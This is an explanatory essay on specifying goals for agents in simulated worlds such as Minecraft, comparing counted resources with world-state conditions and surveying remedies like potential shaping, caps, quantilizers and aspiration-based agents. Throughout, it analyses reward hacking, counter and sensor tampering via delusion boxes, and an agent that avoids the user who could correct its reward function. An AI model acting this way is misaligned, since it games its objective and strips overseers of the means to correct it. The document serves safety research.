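# Goals for agents in simulated worlds: maximising a counted resource or preferring certain world states

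## Two ways to tell a simulated agent what to do

A simulated world is a program that holds a complete description of a small world and updates it by fixed rules. The simplest are grid worlds, in which a marker moves around a board of squares. In John Conway's Game of Life, the world is a grid of live and dead cells, and one rule turns each grid into the next. Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up, carry and stack cubic blocks, is a much larger simulated world. Researchers put agents into such worlds because they can repeat a run, vary it, and look up exactly what happened. An agent here means any program that chooses actions, such as a planner that searches ahead, a neural network that has learned by trial and error, or a language model that writes commands.

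A person can tell a simulated agent what to do in broadly two ways. They can ask it to maximise a quantity, such as diamonds held or money in an account, or they can describe a condition the world should meet, such as a house standing in a particular place or the landscape being intact. A quantity is easy to specify and measure, but it can often increase in ways nobody wanted. A condition is usually closer to what the person had in mind, but someone has to define it, and the exact definition can change whether the condition counts as met.

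### What the simulation holds and what the agent sees

The world state is everything the simulation stores at one moment. In Minecraft, that includes the block at every position, the contents of every chest and the health of every player. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), a study of agents that build working devices in Minecraft, uses S for the set of all world states and sₜ₊₁ ~ τ(· | sₜ) for the update rule. Under this rule, the next state is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the current state. With an agent in the world, the distribution also depends on the agent's action aₜ, so the rule becomes τ(· | sₜ, aₜ).

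The agent rarely sees the state itself. It receives an observation, which is some part or summary of the state, so a goal can refer to facts that the agent cannot check directly. MineRL's *General Information*, the documentation for a set of Minecraft training tasks, describes a wood-cutting task in which the agent receives only a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels. In the diamond task, the agent also receives the item in its hand and a count of how many it carries of each of 18 kinds of item, but diamonds are not one of those kinds. In *LiveCraft* (2026), a test of agents that play Minecraft by sight and in real time, a separate program does the scoring by checking the player's inventory, position and milestones directly in the world state, which the agent cannot read.

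Reward is the number that a learning agent receives at each step, and training adjusts the agent to accumulate more of it. A utility function instead assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes, and the agent need never receive that number. A designer can turn a utility function U into a reward by giving the agent the change in U at each step, U(sₜ₊₁) − U(sₜ). Over a whole run the intermediate terms cancel, so the total reward is U at the end minus U at the start. One of MineRL's navigation tasks works this way, rewarding the agent at every tick for how much closer it has come to the target and penalising it for moving away. The wood-cutting task gives +1 for each log the agent obtains, and the documentation lists no penalty for losing one.

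### Counting and describing

A counter is a number, kept by the simulation or computable from it, that goes up with some countable thing. An agent with a counter goal has to make a counter as large as possible. A world-state goal is either a ranking of whole states of the world or a set of states to reach.

Designers like counters because they are exact, easy to compute and easy to compare. MineRL's diamond task awards points the first time an agent obtains each item on the way to a diamond: 1 for a log, 2 for planks, 8 for a wooden pickaxe, 256 for an iron one and 1,024 for the diamond. A complete run earns 1,571 points, and laboratories can rank their agents by total score without coordinating. Diamonds became a favourite test because getting one takes a long chain of steps. Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* reported it as a first when Google DeepMind's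 system Dreamer learned to collect them without anyone showing it how to play. People also give language models goals of this kind. In *detecting ai agent failure modes in simulations*, Andrzejewski told an agent to maximise diamonds inside a marked region.

The exactness depends on the detailed rules, though. MineRL has a second version of the diamond task with the same reward values, but it rewards the agent every time it obtains an item, not only the first time, so 1,024 logs earn as much reward as one diamond. The two versions are easy to mix up. In the forum thread *How is the "reward" on leaderboard page computed?*, competition entrants found that the once-only version was giving rewards repeatedly.

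One argument for giving an agent conditions to satisfy is that no one knows how to measure some tasks by counting. In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) proposed four Minecraft tasks, each described in a paragraph of English with no reward function. One asks the agent to build itself a house in a village, in the same style as the houses around it, without damaging the village. Counting the blocks placed or the houses built would not capture the style or any damage. They also argue that agents are trained as if the reward function defined what is best in every possible situation, including those its designer never considered, when it is only evidence of what the designer wants.

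Without a formula to score the agents, that competition relied on human judges. They watched videos of two agents at the same task and chose the better one, and a rating system turned many such choices into scores. Shah and colleagues conceded that different people judge the same pair differently, so a second round of judging will not give exactly the same numbers, and that raters may give weight to things that hardly matter. *BEDD* (2023), a dataset built on the same four tasks, added a fifth, obtaining a diamond shovel, with an ordinary reward function. The stated reason was that tasks without a reward are hard to evaluate and researchers need something they can iterate on quickly.

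A world-state goal does not always need a human judge. *SIMA 2* (2025), on an agent that plays many different video games, reports three kinds of check. A program reads the game's state where the game exposes it, and looks for signs such as on-screen messages where a commercial game hides it. Human raters judge the remaining tasks from video. Programs can also check demanding conditions, such as whether a device works over time. In *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* the agent submits a finished world state, the evaluator automatically applies a stimulus such as pressing a button, and a checker goes through the recorded ticks to see whether the device did its job. Conditions that people recognise on sight but cannot spell out, such as a matching style, are hard to automate.

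### Where the two kinds of goal meet

The two kinds of goal overlap, because a counter is itself a function of the world state, and "at least 64 logs in the inventory" describes a set of states just as "a house stands in the village" does. They differ in how much of the state they depend on. A log counter gives the same score to any two states with the same number of logs, even if the village is standing in one and on fire in the other. A goal that also depends on the condition of the village can score them differently, though it may still leave out other parts of the state, such as the sheep.

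Richard Ngo's essay *On Goal-Models* draws a related contrast between utility functions and goal-models, an idea Ngo admits is still rough. A utility function has to return a number for any state of the world, and Ngo argues that this is why the standard examples are functions of simple features, such as the quantities of goods someone consumes. A goal-model is a detailed picture of the wanted thing in which each part fits the others, like the one held by someone who wants to build a great cathedral. The picture guides the builder well when the work is nearly right, but it may not help the builder decide which of two bad cathedrals is worse, or whether to take a gamble between them. An agent that maximises a count can settle both questions, which is an advantage when it has to choose among imperfect outcomes.

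Some goals also concern the course of events, not only how things end. Steven Byrnes, in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, gives the example of wanting humans to remain in control. A ranking of final states can't capture this, because an agent could take control now and hand it back much later, and the final state would look fine. "Mine the diamonds, don't steal them" has the same problem. A simulation can handle such goals by storing a record of events. Minecraft's Java Edition, for example, counts the items each player has mined, picked up and dropped. Once these counts are part of the state, a goal about the state can refer to the past.

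Letting goals range over whole histories also has a drawback. Byrnes cites Rohin Shah's observation that any behaviour is optimal for some preference over histories. For example, a restaurant customer who repeatedly pays a cent to swap one pizza for another, eventually returning to the first and starting again, is wasting money if they care only about which pizza they have, but not if they enjoy making the waiter run.

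### Mayer's planner

Johannes Mayer's *Playing Minecraft with a Superintelligence* shows in short scenes what happens when a very capable agent is given a goal that depends on very little of the world's state. A player, also named Johannes, wants an AI companion to get diamonds. He can read the entire state of his game, and he owns an impossibly fast computer. For every finite sequence of actions the companion could take, the computer copies the world, including a perfect simulation of the player's brain, and runs the sequence to its end. A small program then finds the final states in which the companion has at least one diamond in its inventory and selects the shortest plan that leads to such a state.

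The companion takes a diamond sword from a chest and charges at Johannes, who is carrying diamonds. Johannes considers forbidding swords, but realises that the companion would use an axe instead, so he forbids all attacks on himself. The companion then blows him up with TNT, which does not count as an attack. Next, Johannes requires that he be alive in the final state. The companion picks up Johannes's best pickaxe, which he had worked hard to enchant, and heads for the mine. It runs past the entrance and starts smashing a window, because another storage room two floors down has diamonds in a chest, and going out through the glass and back in through a wall is quicker than using the door. Johannes then realises that he could have looked at the simulated results before letting the companion act.

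None of these goals is to collect as many diamonds as possible; one is enough. The first goal has the form of a world-state goal, a set of acceptable final states, but it fails as one would expect a counter to, because it depends on a single number. The preference for short plans determines everything else. Each repair adds a condition, first on what the companion does along the way and then on whether the player survives. Johannes's last idea instead replaces the formula with a person's judgement of the outcome, much as the BASALT raters judged videos.

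The scenes are limited as evidence because Mayer made up the outcomes and no program ran. The assumption of perfect foresight is still useful because it means the companion finds exactly what the goal describes, so incompetence can't explain the outcomes. The scenes don't show how long the repairs would have to go on. In a world with few enough objects, the list of unwanted shortcuts might run out.

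### Ten diamonds

A smaller world, with numbers attached, makes it possible to work such cases out exactly. It holds 10 diamonds. Three are in a chest, the human player carries 2, and 5 are still in the mine as ore. The agent starts with none and has 60 steps, which it may spend in any order on these actions:

- emptying the chest takes 5 steps
- taking the player's diamonds takes 5 steps
- mining a diamond takes 10 steps for each one
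- dropping a diamond and picking it up again takes 2 steps

The player says "get diamonds". There are at least four counters that a programmer could write down in response.

| Reading | What the counter measures | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Pickups made | Times a diamond has entered the agent's inventory, from any source | 0 |
| Diamonds held at the end | Diamonds in the agent's inventory after step 60 | 0 |
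| Diamonds above ground | Diamonds no longer in the rock, whoever has them | 5 |
| Diamonds in the world | All diamonds, including those still in ore | 10 |

Let h be the number of diamonds the agent holds, b the number in the chest, k the number the player carries, f the number on the floor and m the number in the mine. The second reading is h, the third is h + b + k + f, and the fourth adds m. The first reading counts the agent's pickups, which can't be calculated from these five numbers because two runs can leave every diamond in the same place after different numbers of pickups. The simulation therefore has to store a separate tally.

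All four are reasonable readings of "get diamonds", but none depends on who owned the diamonds. A player who says this most likely wants a world in which the player has more diamonds, the chest is unchanged, and nobody has been robbed.

### Target states and success metrics

"Goal" is also ambiguous in another way. *Two Notions of a Goal* separates the target state, which is the state of the world an agent's actions aim to bring about, from the success metric, which is the quantity the agent uses to represent how valuable a state is. For someone eating an ice cream, the eating is the target state and the brain's reward signal supplies the metric. For a reinforcement learning agent, which learns from reward, the target states are whatever its learned behaviour steers towards, and the metric is the output of the reward function. The essay's author later clarified in a comment that success here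 means success from the agent's point of view, not the designer's. This distinction is independent of the one between counters and conditions, because a success metric can depend on much of the world state and a target state can be as simple as having 64 logs in the inventory.

In Mayer's scenes, the metric determines the target directly. The metric is the test that Johannes writes plus the preference for short plans, and the target is whatever final state the search finds, so changing the test changes the target. In a trained agent, the metric shapes the target through learning. The agent gradually improves its estimates of which states lead to reward, and those estimates freeze when training stops. An agent rewarded for logs might end up steering towards forests if the two always appeared together in training. *Two Notions of a Goal* defines misalignment as a divergence between the target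 states the trainer intended and the ones the agent acquired.

How far reward itself counts as a goal is disputed. The researcher Alex Turner has argued that trained agents do not optimise for reward, and that it only shapes their dispositions. The essay agrees that agents do not typically learn to pursue reward as such. But it argues that an agent that keeps learning needs some quantity to maximise, or it could not weigh using what it already knows against exploring for something better.

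The essay also argues that a reward can be sound even if it fails to capture the state its designer wants. The test is which states the agent ends up pursuing, and the signal that best describes those states is not always the one that best teaches the agent to pursue them. MineRL's diamond task, for example, gives 8 points for a wooden pickaxe because it is a step towards a diamond, though no one running the task wants the pickaxe itself. So a counter that would be a terrible final goal may still be a good training reward, and watching what the trained agent does will show whether it is. Mayer's planner, however, does not learn, so describing its goal badly gives it a bad goal.

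## Formal arguments about counters: repeated events, taken goods and altered counts

A planner that searches every plan chooses the one that scores best, so its choice under each counter in the ten-diamond world can be worked out with simple arithmetic. Resource hacking means raising a counter in a way its designer did not want. An agent can do this by repeating an event that scores, taking goods that already existed, or altering the count itself, which researchers call tampering.

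### Repeating a scored event

Suppose the programmer counts pickups. Emptying the chest takes 5 steps and gives the agent three pickups. In the remaining 55 steps, it could mine, at 10 steps per pickup, or drop a diamond and pick it up again, at 2 steps per pickup. Dropping is much faster, so the agent does this 27 times, scores 3 + 27 = 30 points and leaves all five ore diamonds in the rock. An agent that mined all five and then stopped would score 5.

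In another plan that also scores 30, the agent empties the chest, spends 5 steps taking the player's two diamonds and completes 25 cycles. Both plans are optimal, so whether the agent robs the player depends on how the planner breaks ties.

Designers can create the same problem when they add bonuses to help an agent learn. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a bicycle on a row of four squares, with a goal beyond the right-hand end that is worth 100 points. The bicycle loses 1 point for each ordinary step, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 points for every step to the right. It then gains 2 points for a step right and loses 1 for a step left, a net gain of 1 point each time it goes forward and back. With no time limit, it can score more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

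The slides explain a remedy from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and makes the bonus for moving from s to s′ depend on the difference:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a is the action and γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. If the four squares have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and γ is 1, a step right earns 3 extra points and a step left loses 3. Going right and back therefore loses 2 points in total, the same as without the bonus.

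As with MineRL's navigation reward, the terms in between cancel, so over T steps the discounted bonuses add up to

γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state).

When γ is 1 and the agent returns to where it started, the sum is zero. When γ is below 1, the sum for a cycle of T steps is (γᵀ − 1)Φ(first state), which the agent would also get by standing still for T steps.

The theorem guarantees that a policy, a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state, is optimal with the bonuses if and only if it is optimal without them. This holds because the bonuses lower the long-run value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so their ranking doesn't change. Near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions. If γ is 1, it also assumes that every run eventually reaches a single end state, which the agent can't leave and where it earns nothing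 more. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the world, only bonuses of this form are guaranteed to keep the same policies optimal.

The theorem therefore means that adding a potential keeps the same plans optimal, whatever the original reward is. If that reward counts pickups, the 30-point plan remains optimal under any potential. Potentials are useful when the original reward is sound but hard to learn from. For a learner that keeps a table of estimated values, adding a potential has the same effect as raising each starting estimate by Φ(s), which gives the learner a head start.

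The effect of the bonuses also depends on how the run ends. Suppose Φ is the number of diamonds the agent holds and γ is 1. In the theorem's setting, every run finishes in the same end state, so the bonuses add up to the same total whether the agent finishes with ten diamonds or none. A designer could instead reward each change in the number held and leave out the correction at the end. Dropping and picking up would still cancel, but the total would now equal the number of diamonds held after step 60, which is a new goal that the theorem does not cover.

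### Taking what was already there

The agent holds the most diamonds at the end if it empties the chest in 5 steps, takes the player's diamonds in 5 and mines all the ore in 50. This plan uses exactly 60 steps and gives the agent all 10 diamonds, only 5 of them newly mined, leaving none with the player or in the chest.

Stealing is the best use of the agent's time from the start, even while there is ore left to mine, because the chest yields 0.6 diamonds per step and the player 0.4, while the mine yields 0.1. With 10 steps, the agent would take the five diamonds above ground and mine nothing. With 1,000 steps, it would still rob the player, because once the ore is gone there is no other way to raise the count.

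Rewarding changes in the number of diamonds the agent holds stops it from profiting by repeatedly dropping and picking up the same diamond, because each drop cancels the reward for a pickup. It still rewards theft, because the agent keeps the diamonds it takes. The player's loss would cancel the agent's gain only if the count included the player's diamonds, and the designer would then have to decide whose diamonds to include.

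### Changing the count

An agent can also raise its score by interfering with the counter. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this with a delusion box, an imaginary device that sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action into the world and a program d to the box. The world returns an observation oᵉ, but the agent receives d(oᵉ). At first the box passes observations through unchanged.

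Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealised agents, all too powerful to run on any real computer, would use the box. The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it can program the box to show 1 at every step. If it expects an average reward of r̄ without the box, it will do this once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. For an agent that expects 0.5, the threshold is two thirds.

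A goal-seeking agent, which scores once when it achieves a set goal, also uses the box. Its goal is a test on its observations, and success is worth less the longer it takes, so the agent scores higher by faking the shortest sequence of observations that passes the test than by doing the work. Replacing a count with a condition therefore doesn't prevent tampering when the condition is tested on observations. For example, if a program checks for a house using the agent's camera feed, a picture of a house will pass the check.

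The third agent scores by predicting its own observations, so it programs the box to produce ones that are easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent is the only one that mostly leaves the box alone, because it can learn little about the outside world from a box it programmed itself. However, it isn't useful to a player who wants diamonds. Ring and Orseau argue for these results informally and give full proofs only where they can. They also consider a world that can overwrite the agent's code. In a simple version of this world, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to preserve its own code, because it collects full reward from the box as long as that code keeps running.

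Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes the same weakness in a more ordinary machine. A sensor in a factory counts new paperclips and sends the number to input registers in the agent's computer, and the agent's reward is the number in those registers. The agent can raise that number by making paperclips, by modifying the sensor, or by modifying the computer so that higher numbers appear directly in the registers. Modifying the computer is especially dangerous because it could break any safety software running there. The agent also has an incentive to do it, because if success would put a number like 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ in the registers, even a 1% chance of success gives a far higher expected reward than a day of making paperclips.

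### Judging the future by today's reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study tampering in a grid world where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

The two Θs are settings, represented by tiles on the board. When the agent stands on one, that tile's setting flips between −1 and +1. Another tile holds the user, who wants diamonds. At the start the settings are wrong and reward rocks, but if the agent passes the user, the user corrects them to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both to +1 and gather everything.

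Everitt and colleagues draw this as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds rewards, and circles everything else. One path runs from the agent's first action, A₁, to the next state of the board, S₂, and on to the reward, R₂. Along this path, the agent earns reward by moving stones, which is what the user wants. Another path runs from A₁ through the settings, Θ₂, to R₂, and here the agent earns reward by flipping a setting. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if it lies on a path from a decision to a reward. The diagram can therefore rule out a motive to tamper, but it can't prove one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another.

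Their remedy, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that rewrite their own code, is to have the agent judge every future state by its current reward function. At each step k, the agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) over future steps t, whereas an ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ). Changing a setting later can't raise the agent's score, because the score is calculated with the settings at step k.

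What happens next depends on what the agent assumes about its own later actions.

| How the agent plans | What the best such agent does |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive | Sets both tiles to +1 and gathers rocks and diamonds |
| Uses today's reward function and foresees that a changed one would change its later actions | Avoids the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks |
| Uses today's reward function and plans as if its later actions will keep serving it | Leaves the tiles alone, lets the user correct it and gathers diamonds |

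The rock-gathering agent doesn't tamper by giving itself free points, but it stops the only person who could correct a mistake from doing so. The diamond-gathering agent behaves well, but it may push rocks into the goal area and then have to push them out again after the correction. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents or to seek out the user.

The result depends on assumptions that Everitt and colleagues state. The reward must depend on the state of the world and not on the settings, and the settings must affect the world only through the agent's actions. The second assumption can fail if, for example, other people can inspect the agent's reward function. The agent might then gain by changing the function to persuade them to cooperate.

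Another approach has the agent treat the user's wishes as unknown and learn about them from what the user does. In the grid world, if this agent knows that the user's corrections are trustworthy, it goes straight to the user and then gathers diamonds. But it has a reason to get information by any means that works, and Everitt and colleagues note that it might forcibly interrogate the user. The designer must also specify how the user's behaviour relates to the user's wishes, and if that specification is wrong, the agent may ignore a correct instruction.

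An agent that judges outcomes by its current reward function can still deceive that function. In another version of the grid world, the agent can stick fake diamonds on its camera lens and then walk to the goal area, where the reward function counts them. A reward function with a record of everything the agent had seen and done could give reward only if the agent went one step up, then right, and then stopped. The agent would then gain nothing by faking the picture, but a designer who knew the right moves could simply program them. Everitt and colleagues see more promise in rewarding the agent according to its beliefs about the world, a version of what Bill Hibbard called a model-based utility function.

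The remedy also doesn't improve a bad reward function. If today's reward function counts diamonds held, it gives full credit for a future in which the agent has stolen the player's diamonds. Holtman finds a similar gap in a related design, where people can update the agent's reward function through an input terminal. The agent gains nothing by changing the terminal's signal, but an agent that makes paperclips may still use the terminal for its metal and so destroy the means of correcting it. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping a more easily obtained supply of scrap nearby.

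### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a more general account of how a proxy, a stand-in for what the designer wants, can go wrong. Let J(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

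J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, switching from π to π′ increases one reward and decreases the other. If the set contains no such pair, the reward functions are unhackable, even if some policies tie on one or both rewards.

In the ten-diamond world, an agent that mines all five diamonds ends with 5, while one that empties the chest, robs the player and mines four ends with 9. Someone who values each newly mined diamond at +1 and each stolen one at −1 would score these plans at 5 and −1. The number held and that person's values are therefore a hackable pair, because the second plan raises the first measure and lowers the other.

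A reward can leave something out without being hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values all three equally. Rewarding it for only the attic and bedroom is safe, because this never scores a plan that cleans fewer rooms above one that cleans more. If it is rewarded for the attic alone, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms. Weighting the rooms wrongly can also matter. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are actually worth 1, 1.5 and 2, counting them equally does no harm. But if the kitchen is worth 3, a count of rooms ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen.

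These safe cases exist because the robot has only eight possible plans. The main theorem covers much larger sets of policies, including the set of all policies that may choose their actions at random. On that set, a proxy and the true reward are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

The argument is simplest for agents that can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between two policies, then follow the chosen one to the end. If two reward functions are unhackable and neither scores all policies equally, some policy is best for both and some policy is worst for both. Let πλ be the policy that follows the best one with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Any other policy π scores the same as πα on the first reward function, for some α, and the same as πβ on the second, for some β. Suppose α is smaller than β, and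 let δ be a number between them. Then πδ scores higher than π on the first reward function and lower on the second, so the pair is hackable, which contradicts the assumption. The same happens if α is larger, so α and β must be equal for every policy, and the two reward functions rank policies in the same order.

The theorem also applies to sets that contain only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones. It doesn't apply to a finite list of policies. If at least two policies on the list behave differently, every reward function has an unhackable counterpart that ranks the policies differently and doesn't score them all the same. One way to make a proxy safe is therefore to restrict what the agent can do.

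The theorem applies to any two reward functions, so it gives no special support to world-state goals. A reward for a standing house and an undamaged village is also hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the designer would. The theorem shows only that a bad switch between policies exists, not that an agent will find it or that much would go wrong. The definition of hackability treats tiny disagreements and harmless cases the same as disasters. Skalse and colleagues point out that a dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change and score badly at washing dishes, but nobody needs to worry that training will lead it to do so. They leave measuring the likelihood and severity of hacking to later work. They conclude that, in practice, designers should restrict the agent's policies, restrict how hard it optimises, or stop relying on reward maximisation.

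### Putting a cap on the count

The simplest restriction is a cap, which replaces the count c with min(c, N) so that anything above N adds nothing. Holtman gives the paperclip agent a cap of 5,000 per step. Without the cap, the agent would always take a 1% chance of putting 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ in the registers. With it, that chance is worth at most 50 per step, so an agent that can make 100 paperclips without tampering would do worse by taking it. A reliable way of tampering could still score higher, though, if production without tampering falls well short of the cap.

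Holtman therefore adds burglar sensors around the counting equipment, with a penalty for setting them off. Let B be the most that the agent could gain by tampering. If it has a 99% chance of getting past the sensors and the penalty is 200B, the expected penalty is 0.01 × 200B = 2B, which is more than it could gain. All of this depends on the agent predicting the effects of its actions fairly accurately, and on someone choosing a cap that stays sensible for the agent's whole life. Holtman suggests letting people update the cap.

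Capping the number of diamonds held at 5 removes the agent's reason to take all ten, but a planner that prefers short plans will still steal. Emptying the chest and robbing the player takes 10 steps, while mining five diamonds takes 50, and both score 5.

Uncertainty gives the agent a reason to keep acting even after it has reached its target. Suppose it has its five diamonds but there is a 1% chance that the player will take them all back before the end. Its expected score is 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. If it can build a wall that cuts the risk to 0.1%, the expected score rises to 4.995. A second wall might raise it to 4.9995. Each gain is about a tenth of the one before, but a maximiser will still take it, however much stone or time it uses, unless the counter deducts points for them. An agent told to maximise the probability of having at least five diamonds has the same incentive, because the walls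 raise its score from 0.99 to 0.999 and then to 0.9999. It might also find that locking up the player protects the diamonds better than a wall does.

A penalty for effort would make the agent stop. At 0.001 points per step, the agent would spend up to 45 steps on the first wall and only 4 on the second. But the penalty covers only what the designer thought to include. If it counts steps and ignores what happens to the player, the agent still has reason to lock up the player if it can do so quickly.

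### Choosing at random from the better plans

Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor introduced in a 2015 paper, limit optimisation in a different way. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as the plans that human players tend to follow, and ranks those plans by the count. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the relative probabilities of the base distribution. With q at 0.1 and human plans as the base, it picks from the tenth of those plans with the highest counts.

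This gives a bound on harm that doesn't require anyone to describe the harm. If a plan has probability p in the base distribution, the quantilizer chooses it with probability at most p/q. So for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

If one human plan in 1,000 involves robbing somebody, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will rob somebody at most once in 100 runs on average. In the ten-diamond world, a maximiser that counts the diamonds it holds robs the player every time.

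The bound is only as good as the base distribution, and it weakens as the designer lowers q to get better results. At q = 0.001, it allows the quantilizer to rob somebody in every run. If robbery produces the highest counts, the top thousandth of the plans will consist of robberies, and the quantilizer will always choose one. SatisfIA, a volunteer research project on agents that don't maximise, points out that simple quantilizing over complete policies soon becomes infeasible, because the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Quantilizing each action separately would take less computation, but the factor 1/q then applies at every step. Over 60 steps with q = 0.5, the combined factor is 2⁶⁰, or about a billion billion, which makes the bound useless for all but the most unlikely harms.

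### Aiming at a set value

The SatisfIA project proposes giving the agent a target number, called an aspiration, which the expected total of some quantity must equal. This differs from satisficing, where the agent only has to reach a minimum. An agent that needs at least five diamonds may collect ten every time, but an agent whose expected total must equal five can't.

The agent first works out the largest and smallest expected totals it could achieve. If its model of the world is correct, it can meet any aspiration between them and none outside. Every aspiration in that range is achievable because the agent can toss a suitably weighted coin to decide whether to maximise or minimise the total. In the ten-diamond world, a fair coin toss between holding all ten diamonds and holding none gives an expected total of five, and the agent robs the player half the time. SatisfIA gives the example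 of an agent that is asked to restore the Earth's former average temperature and randomises between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

The actual algorithm avoids this by proceeding in small steps. For each available action, the agent calculates the range of expected totals that would still be possible after it, and picks a target within that range. It then selects one action whose target is no higher than its current aspiration and one whose target is no lower, and chooses between them with probabilities that make the average target equal the aspiration. After seeing the resulting state, it rescales the chosen action's target to fit the range that is now possible. The project includes a proof that this procedure meets the aspiration in any finite world without cycles, if the agent's predictions are right.

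The main benefit is that the designer can use other criteria to choose among policies, since usually only a few achieve the maximum but many achieve a given value in between. The SatisfIA project has found it hard to write good criteria. In one example, an agent wants fourteen apples within a week and can harvest or eat up to six a day. A rule meant to keep its targets away from the extremes made it harvest the maximum on the first two days. A similar rule about daily harvests made it do nothing for four days and then rush. The project attributes these results to the rules covering only one step ahead, and is working on criteria that cover more.

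An expected value can also hide a lot of variation. Suppose an agent can buy one apple or none on each of two days, and aims for an expected total of one. If it scales its target in proportion, it will toss a coin each day to decide whether to buy. It will then end up with no apples a quarter of the time and two apples another quarter, although it could have bought exactly one. SatisfIA also acknowledges that an agent might meet its own aspiration while causing another agent to maximise, a problem its current work doesn't address.

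An agent can also reach the right number by unacceptable means. With an aspiration of five diamonds, it can mine them, take them from the chest and the player, or, if it can edit the display that shows its count, set the display to five. SatisfIA hopes that general safety criteria, such as limits on how much the agent changes its surroundings, will steer it away from the worst options. But the project warns that any combination of such criteria may omit something important and become another misspecified objective. It therefore recommends that agents keep some randomness in their choices and never strictly minimise the combined criterion.

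## Formal arguments about world states: saying which conditions are wanted

To aim at the world itself rather than at camera images, which a picture could fake, an agent needs a goal about things it can't see directly. It can have such a goal if it builds a model of the world and applies the goal to the model.

### Scoring the modelled world

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, starts from how people judge the state of the world. Hibbard's dogs are out of sight, but Hibbard believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges them reasonably happy. This judgement depends on a mental picture of the dogs, which someone who cares about them has a reason to keep accurate. People watching a film see false images, but they treat them as make-believe and don't change their picture of the real world.

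An agent with a model-based utility function works in three steps. First, it learns a model. Given its history h of actions and observations, it looks for the program q that maximises

P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|).

P(h | q) is the probability that program q would produce the observations in h in response to the actions in h, and |q| is the program's length in bits, so the agent prefers short programs that fit the evidence. A separate utility function rewards the agent only for learning until its model predicts well, and then the agent switches to its real goal.

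Second, the agent searches the model for whatever the goal mentions. The designer supplies a specification, such as a name, a description or some photographs, because the model doesn't exist yet and the designer can't point to the right part of it. In one of Hibbard's examples, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, so the agent must find both John Smith and his health in its model.

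Third, the agent scores the modelled history. Let z be one possible history of the model's hidden states, and let u_q(h, z) be its utility. The agent can't see z, so it takes an average weighted by probability:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z).

Suppose the goal is to have a diamond in the chest. If the agent's history makes it 90% likely that there is one, the score is 0.9.

Suppose the agent considers taping a picture of a full chest over its camera. It predicts that it would see diamonds, but its history would also include the taping. In the agent's model, the image would come from the picture and the chest would still be empty, so the plan would score close to 0. This is why Hibbard makes utility depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations.

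Hibbard tests the idea on two tiny worlds in which the agent can overwrite its own observations, a simple form of the delusion box. The first world has three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the old value of s, and v takes the old value of r. The new s is true if exactly one of the old r and v was true, except that 1% of the time it takes the opposite value. The agent sees s and v but not r, and it scores 1 each time its guess matches r.

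The pairs of values the agent sees usually repeat in a cycle of seven. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to track a position in this cycle, so the agent can infer a third variable. "The variable I can't observe" then matches r in the model. If the agent overwrote its readings, it would miss the occasional 1% flips and guess r less accurately. It would expect a lower score as a result, so it leaves its readings alone.

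In the second world, the agent must predict a variable that it can see and that takes a new random value every four steps. If the agent keeps watching, it predicts correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, so its average score is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it overwrites its readings, it averages 0.5.

Both worlds involve chance, which gives the agent a reason to keep observing. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. It would then lose nothing by fooling its sensors, though it would still have no reason to do so. Many simulations, including the Game of Life, are deterministic. Hibbard also acknowledges that two examples don't prove the result for a broad class of agents, and that a specification may match nothing in the learned model.

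### Where the score comes from

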